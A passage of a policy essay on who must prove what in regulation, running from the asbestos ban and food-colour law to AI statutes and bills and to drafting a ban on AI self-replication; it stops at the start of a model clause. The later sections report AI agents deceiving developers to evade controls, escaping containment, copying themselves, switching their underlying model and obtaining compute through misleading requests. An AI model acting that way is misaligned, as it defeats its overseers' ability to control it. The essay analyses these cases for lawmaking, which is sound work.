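Asbestos came under a very different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk", using the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection. EPA started work on asbestos in 1979. It reviewed more than a hundred studies, concluded that asbestos might cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 banned nearly all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future benefits,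 at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but held that EPA also had to show that milder measures, such as warning labels and stricter workplace rules, would not be enough. EPA had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation. The court told it to start with the mildest option and work upwards, estimating the costs and benefits of each.

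Some of the court's criticisms were sound. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. EPA had refused to consider the danger from substitutes, even though some were known carcinogens. It had also counted lives saved only up to 2000, though asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and then cited the uncounted later lives to justify the high cost. But the court demanded a great deal of an agency that had already spent ten years on one substance, whereas under the Delaney Clause a single animal study could be enough to ban a food additive.

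Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a "dead letter" after this defeat, because EPA stopped trying to use it to ban chemicals. When EPA announced a new asbestos ban in March 2024, it said the ruling had "significantly weakened" its authority, according to E&E News' *Biden admin bans asbestos*.

Congress had made the new ban possible by amending the Act in 2016. It removed the words "least burdensome" and told EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) explains that EPA must now review chemicals already in use and restrict those that pose an unreasonable risk. Congress shifted the burden further for new chemicals by requiring companies to wait for EPA's decision before starting production. Previously, they could start after 90 days if EPA had not objected.

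The 2024 rule covers chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still used. PBS's *EPA announces comprehensive ban on asbestos* reports that more than 50 countries had banned asbestos by then. Some American manufacturers have up to 12 years to stop using it, according to EHN's *Trump administration abandons plan to weaken asbestos ban after public pushback*. In 2025 the Trump administration planned to rewrite the rule, but that July it dropped the plan and said it would defend the rule (PBS's *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban* (2025) described an outcry from opponents of asbestos).

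On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned EPA's first asbestos ban, dismissed every challenge to the second in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). Chemical companies' associations had argued that the rule went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups had argued that it did not go far enough. None of them proved standing, which required showing that the rule injured them or their members in a way a court could remedy. The ban is therefore in force, but no appeals court has approved EPA's reasoning. Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the ban does not apply to asbestos already in older buildings.

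EPA still carries a heavy burden of proof. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down a similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, because "substantial evidence" did not support it. EPA had found in 2020 that 47 of the solvent's 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk to health (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). The 2016 amendments ended EPA's duty to search for the mildest remedy but did not make companies prove that chemicals already on the market are safe.

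### How much each mistake cost

Differences in what each agency had to prove explain much of why one law prohibited a risk of one in 19 billion, while for decades the agency enforcing the other could not ban a substance known to kill people.

| | Delaney Clause for colours | Toxic Substances Control Act before 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency had to find | That the dye causes cancer in people or animals | An unreasonable risk that no milder measure would adequately reduce |
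| If the agency did nothing | A new dye stayed off the market | An existing chemical stayed on it |
| Did the cost of a ban count? | No | Yes |
| Typical mistake | Banning dyes that posed almost no risk | Leaving asbestos on sale |

The asbestos failure looks worse, but not by as much as the death toll suggests. PBS reported that asbestos is linked to more than 40,000 American deaths a year, but because the diseases develop so slowly, most of those deaths come from exposure long before 1989. EPA estimated that its first ban would save at most 202 lives in thirteen years, though it didn't count later deaths. Manufacturers were already abandoning asbestos, partly because of workplace limits and partly because of lawsuits, which multiplied after the Fifth Circuit upheld an insulation worker's claim in 1973. But liability came too late for people who had already inhaled the fibres, and it bankrupted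 Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, in 1982.

The Delaney Clause's absolute ban worked best on substances that fit Delaney's remark about eye appeal and mattered only for their looks. Consumers lost very little when it removed an orange dye from cosmetics, but losing saccharin would have mattered to people with diabetes, and Congress would not allow it.

### Who should have to prove that an AI system is safe

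In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argue that developers of exceptionally capable future systems should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They recommend safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies already write them in industries such as aviation and medical devices.

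The history of chemical regulation is the best evidence for this position. The 1976 Act let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on sale, and EPA generally needed evidence of danger or wide exposure before it could order a company to test one. Companies that did not look for danger could therefore keep selling their chemicals. Rothschild says that the vast majority of these chemicals have never been tested for safety. A developer that must prove its model safe has a reason to investigate it, and can usually do so more cheaply than a regulator. Supporters also point out that a government can lift an unnecessary ban, but may be unable to recall a system that has spread beyond its developer's control.

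Opponents of precautionary bans think losing AI's potential benefits is the larger danger. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that basing laws on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes. He would let people experiment by default and deal with harms as they appear. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". Drug regulation offers some evidence for the opponents' worry. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that new drugs became rarer in other countries too, so the law cannot explain the whole decline. Drug regulators also have a personal reason to be too cautious, since the public can identify the victims of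 a drug they approved but not the patients who died waiting for one.

A more practical objection is that nobody knows how to prove a general-purpose model safe. A drug company tests one product, for one illness, on a defined group of patients. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and a developer cannot test for a danger that no one has thought of. Flemming said much the same about safe doses of carcinogens, and Congress concluded that it should ban them all. A licence that requires proof no one can supply is in effect a ban. Supporters can accept this for the most dangerous systems and argue that being unable to show safety is a good reason to stop. For ordinary systems, they need a standard that developers can meet, such as a maximum probability of a specified harm.

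Both sides can agree that two of Rawls's conditions for maximin are met, since reliable probabilities are missing and the worst outcomes are intolerable. They disagree about the third, that society would lose little by waiting. A food colour offered almost no benefit, whereas advanced AI may speed up medical research, and patients who die during a delay cannot benefit when the government lifts the ban. Maximin is easier to defend for a ban on systems copying themselves without permission, which gives up very little, than for a halt to all development of more capable models, where both the feared loss and the hoped-for gain are enormous.

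### Precaution in competition law

Lianos argues for precaution in competition law, a field that has mostly resisted it. American antitrust judges want long experience of a practice before they condemn it outright, and critics of enforcement consider mistakes especially harmful in new industries. Lianos replies that both positions depend on knowledge that authorities lack when a technology is new. Cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, and it usually assumes that a market will settle after a disturbance. But AI markets have feedback loops, such as more users bringing in more data, which attracts more users, and they can tip suddenly towards one company. In earlier digital markets, competition authorities often intervened only after the market had tipped.

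Lianos would have authorities give more weight to evidence of serious and irreversible harm than to evidence of benefits, accepting more false positives as a result. They could also use presumptions triggered by certain facts, and choose remedies in steps, learning from each before going further.

Pricing algorithms are one case where a regulator could act early. Emilio Calvano and colleagues let algorithms learn by trial and error in a simulated market, where they settled on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. A precautionary authority might act on that evidence, without waiting years for real cases, by presuming harm when competitors in a concentrated market use such algorithms and letting them prove otherwise. But results from a simulation with a few sellers and stable demand may not carry over to real shops, and the presumption would then burden software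 that lowers prices.

The argument is also weaker where authorities can undo the harm, as they sometimes can in markets. Lianos distinguishes harms that cost a modest amount to reverse from those that are prohibitively expensive to reverse. A court can end an exclusive contract in a day, but breaking up a company that controls a market may take a decade of litigation, and the rivals it drove out may never return.

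## What current AI laws and bills require to be shown

Legislators have not settled on one way to divide the burden of proof in AI laws, and Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses two. The article lists practices that are unlawful throughout the EU. For some, the enforcer must prove harm or its likelihood, while for others it need only prove that a company did what the article describes, although people usually call all of these prohibitions bans.

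### Two kinds of ban in Article 5

Violations of the ban on manipulation are among the hardest to prove. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The enforcer has to show that a company marketed or used such a system, and that the system's aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also show that this led somebody to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that the decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. A companion ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation has the same harm requirement.

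Neither ban requires proof that the company meant to harm anyone. The European Commission notes in its *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025), which do not bind courts, that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data without its developer intending it. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts, so an app that persuades adults to overspend by a few euros would probably not qualify.

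The EU's ban on face scraping does not require proof of harm. A company breaks the law if it markets or uses an AI system that builds a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The ban on inferring workers' emotions does not require it either. If a call centre uses AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, the enforcer does not have to show that any employee lost a promotion because of it. The EU's legislators banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools because they doubted the science behind it and worried about the power that employers and schools hold.

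These bans are narrower than they sound, because the enforcer must still prove every element. The emotion ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission reads "safety" as protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Software that detects a driver's tiredness falls outside the ban because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. Software that looks for anger in written messages is also outside the ban because it uses no biometric data. The call centre could analyse its customers' voices, because customers are not at work. The scraping ban does not stop a company from collecting faces to train an image generator that doesn't identify people.

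The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has the most exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for particular victims, such as kidnapped or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must normally authorise each use. The ban covers only live use, so it does not apply to officers who run recorded footage through the same software the next day, though other parts of the Act regulate what they do.

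In 2026 the EU banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. Early that year, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced large numbers of such images. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the ban was part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply in December and, like the ban on face scraping, treats the practice as wrong in itself, so enforcers don't need evidence that a victim suffered distress or lost a job. For images of adults, consent matters in the same way as authorisation in the replication example.

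Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have announced such a fine by early December 2026. Regulators have so far relied more on older laws. In September 2024, before the scraping ban applied, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company with a database of billions of faces, €30.5 million under privacy law. When the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's images in January 2026, it used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It is therefore hard to say whether leaving out the harm element has made Article 5 easier to enforce.

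### Proving what a developer meant in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 (TRAIGA) bases its prohibitions on intent. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also forbids systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material. As with attempted assault, the state does not have to prove that the intended harm occurred.

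An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, which is a negligence standard. The enacted law instead provides that a disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, is not enough by itself to show intent. Suppose a developer learns in testing that its hiring model rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men, but sells it anyway. The developer knows about the effect but may not want it.

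The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), in which a woman challenged Massachusetts's preference for veterans in public jobs, which overwhelmingly favoured men. The Court held that a legislature discriminates on purpose only if it acts "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Massachusetts won even though it had known the effect. If Texas courts read TRAIGA the same way, the hiring developer's test results would help Texas's case but would not be enough to win it.

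Since companies rarely write down an unlawful purpose, the state would usually have to infer one. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), a dispute over zoning and race, the Supreme Court said judges could look at a decision's background, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time. For an AI developer, the equivalent evidence would be design documents, the choice of training data, the hidden instructions given to a model, advertising, and what managers did after a warning. After receiving a complaint, the Texas attorney general, who alone can bring a case, may demand information about a system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards.

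Even complete records might not prove intent. A developer may train a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot may then encourage a suicidal user to self-harm, although nobody designed it to. The effect on the user's behaviour could be enough under the EU's manipulation ban, but in Texas the attorney general would have to show that the developer intended that effect. In a large company, one employee may have seen the alarming test, another chosen the training method and a third approved the release, without any of them having the forbidden purpose. "Sole intent" is even harder to prove, because a single legitimate purpose rules it out. An app that its maker advertises only for illegal images might meet that standard, but a general image model almost certainly would not.

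TRAIGA gives companies other protections. The attorney general must give them 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A developer is not liable for somebody else's misuse of its system, and it has a defence if it discovered the problem through its own testing. The penalty for a violation that the company cannot fix is $80,000 to $200,000.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. Developers can look for faults with less fear if finding one does not make them liable, and honest companies can experiment without worrying about how a court will later judge their caution. But the law mainly reaches people who build systems for bad purposes, many of whom are already breaking other laws. It does little about careless developers, the more likely source of some of the dangers people fear from advanced AI. For example, TRAIGA would not apply if a model copied itself without permission because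 its developer had skipped a security check.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to careful and careless developers alike, but mostly require them to disclose information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains that the company supported such laws because detailed rules written too early might impose pointless work and miss the main dangers. Developers would report their tests and incidents first, and legislators could use that evidence to write more precise laws later. Kotowski and colleagues modelled much the same argument for learning before regulating banks.

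Coverage depends on the computing used to train a model and, for some rules, the developer's revenue. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and applies its strictest rules to developers with at least $500 million in revenue (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). Illinois uses the same definition, and New York adopted it through amendments in March 2026. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, poses systemic risk. Developers can contest that presumption, whereas the state laws set a fixed threshold.

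An enforcer can check both numbers against a company's accounts and training records, so this is the easiest element to prove. But the numbers may not identify the right companies. Maldonado argues that the computing threshold has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration first used it in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, and the research group Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will have passed it by 2030.

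Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It has 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

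Failure to publish or report is a violation in itself. To prove it, the attorney general must show that the law covers the company and that a required document is missing, late or false. The attorney general need not show that the model was dangerous, that anyone was harmed or that the company meant to hide something, much as a tax authority can penalise a late return without proving that any tax is owed. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that disclosure should be mandatory because developers might otherwise cut back their safety programmes to keep up with rivals.

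The duty to follow the framework is less of a bright-line rule, because the company decides what the framework contains. A promise to run a named test before every release is easy to enforce, unlike a promise to consider "appropriate" tests, which a cautious lawyer will prefer. The law therefore gives developers some reason to write vaguely, although it requires them to cover certain subjects and lets the public see what they wrote.

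These laws refer to harm in their definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that injured 40 people would not meet this definition, nor would three separate attacks that each did $900 million in damage.

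This definition limits what a developer has to assess and describe, and it narrows the duty to report incidents too. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, causing death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

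Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone has suffered harm. If a model copied itself onto someone else's servers and harmed nobody, its developer might have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived the developer. So the enforcer will usually have to prove that the incident caused harm, though not that the failure to report it did.

Several events in 2026 have exposed gaps in incident-reporting laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that state laws may be poorly equipped for incidents like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It argues that European law also has important limits, and that regulators should interpret it according to its purpose so that similar incidents are reported. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power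 Jurisdictions*, European law requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed period. An enforcer would have to argue about how much delay was undue, whereas California sets a 15-day deadline.

The other two states' laws differ from California's mainly in details. New York allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The state will be able to prove a violation by showing that no audit took place.

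Legislators in California and New York first passed more ambitious bills. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar prohibition when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but the amended Act does not. Under either prohibition, the enforcer would have had to prove how dangerous a model was and that the danger was unreasonable. The disclosure laws are much easier to enforce, but a developer that accurately describes a dangerous model may have fully complied with them.

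### Anthropic's draft bill and the power to block a model

Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI bill in Congress. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026, and many AI safety advocates attacked it at once. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model's release or use if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

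The bill would not require proof that a catastrophe had happened, or that the developer had intended or even carelessly allowed one. It is still a demanding harm-based standard, because the department must persuade a judge on four points: the source of the danger, its size, its imminence and the lack of an alternative. If the department had an 80% chance of succeeding on each point (an invented figure) and the points were independent, it would win only 41% of its cases. They would not be fully independent, since evidence of one often supports another, but each additional element gives the developer another way to win.

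The last condition is similar to the one that led a court to overturn the first American asbestos ban, which had taken ten years to prepare. With an AI model, the department might have to show that fixes such as stronger filters, closer monitoring or a limited release would not be enough, and its evidence could go out of date while it did so.

The procedure would add to the difficulty. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the developer's models. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use, which in the error-cost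 model is the harm of a mistaken refusal.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar", according to Novara Media, and said the bill would make people less safe than no legislation at all. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He says the government already did something like this to Anthropic's model Fable 5, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. He thinks a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court would be much better.

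Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had taken the risk threshold from existing California law. He said the threshold would not affect developers' liability or the government's other powers, and that it should probably be reconsidered. He also said courts should apply a meaningful burden of proof because the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse, but that the burden should not be so high that nobody could use the power when it was needed.

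The first part of this reply is accurate, but California's SB 53 uses the numbers for a different purpose. They determine which dangers a developer must assess and disclose, so if the threshold is too high, the public learns less than it should. In Anthropic's draft, the same threshold would determine whether the government could stop a dangerous model. A legislator might reasonably accept 50 deaths as the threshold for requiring a company to write a report and still want officials to intervene when a model threatens 20 lives.

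Cimino also compared the proposed procedure with the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Labor Department can ask a court to stop a practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm, even to one worker, before the ordinary procedure could deal with it. The court can also issue a temporary order, lasting up to five days, without hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz cites this procedure as evidence that even ordinary dangers justify acting first. It also shows that harm can be imminent without being only hours away, so a legislature could define an AI danger as imminent if the harm was likely to come before a normal case could finish.

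The best argument for a high bar is that blocking a widely used model could itself do great damage. Hospitals and businesses might lose software they rely on, and a government could threaten a shutdown to punish a company it disliked. Hashim, who opposes the bill, describes it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted. An independent court offers real protection against such targeting, but it could offer the same protection with fewer elements to prove, or by reviewing an order soon after it took effect. An earlier framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a broader power to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", along with safeguards against misuse.

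The high bar mattered more because the draft also restricted other authorities. Stanciuc reports that it barred every other agency and official from suspending a model, and Hashim reports that it was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Anthropic has said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite it. Hashim does say the draft has good provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research.

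### The FRONTIER Act before and after its revision

Critics of Anthropic's draft compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a discussion draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the discussion draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte introduced the bill in July, with Trahan among the original cosponsors.

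The original bill relied mostly on disclosure and auditing. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its requirements, which varied with the developer's size: risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports, continuing assessments, and "model cards" (short public descriptions of a model). Coverage depended partly on how much a company spent on AI research and development. As in California, an enforcer would generally have had to prove that a covered company had missed a required step. The bill would also have replaced the California, New York and Illinois laws with a single national standard.

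The bills differ most in what they expect of auditors. The FRONTIER Act would set standards or licensing requirements for independent evaluators, while Hashim notes that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. Developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator a developer chooses may be the government's only source of information inside the company. If that evaluator did not investigate thoroughly, Commerce would have little evidence to show a judge, whatever the law required.

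Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, reports that the new version would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force. But it would set no binding federal safety standards. Developers would know that the government could block a dangerous model, but not exactly what would make a model dangerous enough to block. In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard rather than a rule, and the first official to apply it might face the question that Montana's attorney general could not answer. The alternative is for Congress to set safety thresholds now, when few people can say where they should be.

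### What 127 prohibitions forbid

Legislators elsewhere have mostly avoided that problem by banning uses of AI instead of dangerous capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer. It leaves out the United States, China, and all defence and national security law. It found 127 prohibitions in laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills. Of these, 90 forbid a use of AI, such as manipulating voters; 24 forbid a capability; and 13 forbid a harmful outcome.

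The prohibitions are concentrated in manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice, where a legislature can often extend an existing offence to cover the AI version and leave enforcement to the police or an existing regulator. Few prohibitions address the worst dangers. The researchers found one on helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. A few instruments address loss of control. Those from the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, while India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions. No two jurisdictions use the same threshold or trigger for loss of control.

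A regulator enforcing a ban on a use must wait until somebody does the forbidden thing, but not until it hurts anyone. The researchers are therefore only partly right when they conclude in their summary that enforcement "waits on harm" because so many prohibitions target use. Europe bans both face scraping and manipulation as uses, but only the manipulation ban requires harm or its likelihood. The thirteen outcome prohibitions therefore do not include every rule that makes an enforcer prove harm, and the study does not count how many of the other 114 have a harm element.

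Capability bans could let a regulator act earliest, since it can test a model before release, but few current ones would support a legal case. Only about a fifth are legally binding, compared with half of the bans on uses. Ten of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, mostly in ethics documents. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect, so a test result cannot prove a violation.

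Even when enforcers don't have to prove harm, they still have to learn that a breach took place. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not mention any way of detecting one. The share is highest among absolute bans, at 27 of 39, partly because many of them are in criminal statutes and ethics charters that rely on complaints or ordinary policing. The prohibitions that do name a method usually leave the company to monitor itself, and only about eight of the 127 identify an outside monitor. These figures describe what legal texts contain, not what officials do, and police can investigate a crime without a clause telling them to.

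The table compares what an enforcer would have to prove under the main laws and bills, apart from showing that the law covers the defendant.

| Law or bill | Act or omission | Harm or risk | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | Marketing or using a system that distorts behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | No intent to harm |
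| EU bans on face scraping and on emotion recognition at work | Marketing or using the system | None | None |
| TRAIGA | Developing or deploying the system | None | Intent; sole intent for some violations |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Failing to publish or report | None for publishing; most reports are due only after harm | None |
| Original FRONTIER Act | Missing a required audit, assessment or report | None for most duties | None |
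| Anthropic's draft, for a blocking order | None; the model's risk is enough | Imminent catastrophic risk that no alternative would prevent | None |

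## Drafting a ban on autonomous replication

None of these laws and bills would simply forbid an AI system to copy itself without permission, although leading scientists called for such a ban in March 2024. They met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of talks between Chinese and Western researchers, and drew up a list of "red lines" for AI, published as the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the first, no system should "be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and ...". The ban extends to creating new systems of similar or greater ability, and developers would have to show, for example by testing or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the line. The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International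 Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea to the United Nations in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but its website gives as one example a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its lead organisers, wrote that he had at one point been almost sure the text should not name concrete red lines, because the campaign had to start from politicians' current position. He agreed that the next step was to push for concrete ones.

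Governments have agreed on much less than a ban on autonomous replication. At Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective safeguards, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website. UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recounts. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at their 2026 summit. The campaign's list of precedents includes no agreement between governments to ban replication, and the campaign's deadline is less than four weeks away.

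### "Be able to" or "must not"

The Beijing statement and the Global Call's example describe capability bans, which a developer could break by building a system that is able to copy itself but never does. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council, instead lists a conduct ban, under which AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves".

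Neither capability ban gives the success rate at which a system becomes "able". The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two thresholds for self-replication and six other risks. The "yellow line" is an early warning, and the "red line" marks what is intolerable. A statute could require closer monitoring at the lower threshold and forbid release at the upper one, but somebody would have to choose both numbers.

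Neither wording specifies whom a court could fine. An AI system cannot pay a penalty, so the law has to choose between the developer that trained the model, the company that deployed it and the person who gave it a task. With an open-weight model, the developer may know nothing about the copying. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes copies that keep running after an organisation believes it has shut them down, and still attributes their actions to the organisation that first deployed them. That identifies a defendant but not the number of violations. If one unauthorised copy makes a thousand more, a penalty of $1 million per violation could come to $1 million or $1 billion. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would keep an agent and its copies within one legal entity, an "A-corp", so that the law could govern them whether or not the agent cared what happened to its copies.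 This depends on the copies staying inside the entity, and an escaped copy may not.

The law also has to define a copy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides autonomous replication into exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an external server, and adaptation, in which it adjusts to its new surroundings. Weights that are copied but never run would meet only the first part of that definition.

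Some agents can replicate without moving any weights. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and run on a separate language model, so they need to copy only the files. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tests a tiny model with 10,761 weights that changes its weights each time it passes them on, so its offspring is never an exact copy. Collins (2026) reported in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that one agent had changed the model it ran on. A ban that covered only weights would miss OpenClaw agents. Models that mutate would also escape if the ban covered only exact copies. The Beijing wording avoids this second problem by including new systems of similar ability, but it may also cover a model that does most of the work of training its successor.

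The phrase "explicit human approval" leaves a larger gap, because it does not specify whose approval counts. A criminal who releases a self-copying system to break into other people's computers has approved every copy. The law could close this gap by also requiring approval from the owner of the computer that receives the copy. Approval should also be informed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that obtains extra computing power from its developer by submitting requests that look legitimate. An employee might approve such requests without knowing their purpose. The words "and assistance" might also prohibit a well-run safety test, because a researcher who tells a model to copy itself and then leaves it to work alone has approved the copying but not assisted it.

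Finally, the legislature must decide whether a company violates the ban only if it knew about the copying. If knowledge is required, companies have a reason not to look for copying. If ignorance is no defence, as in the English case about the lottery ticket, a court may punish a careful company for something it could hardly have prevented. A legislature could compromise by presuming a violation unless the company proves it took specified precautions.

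### Two model clauses and five cases

A flat ban might read as follows. This clause and the next are illustrations, not proposals from any legislature.

> The operator of an AI system commits a violation if the system makes a working copy of itself, exact or altered, without advance approval from both the operator and the owner of the receiving computer. This applies even if the operator did not know about the copying. Approval may cover a class of copies if it limits their number and location.

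A harm-based version might read:

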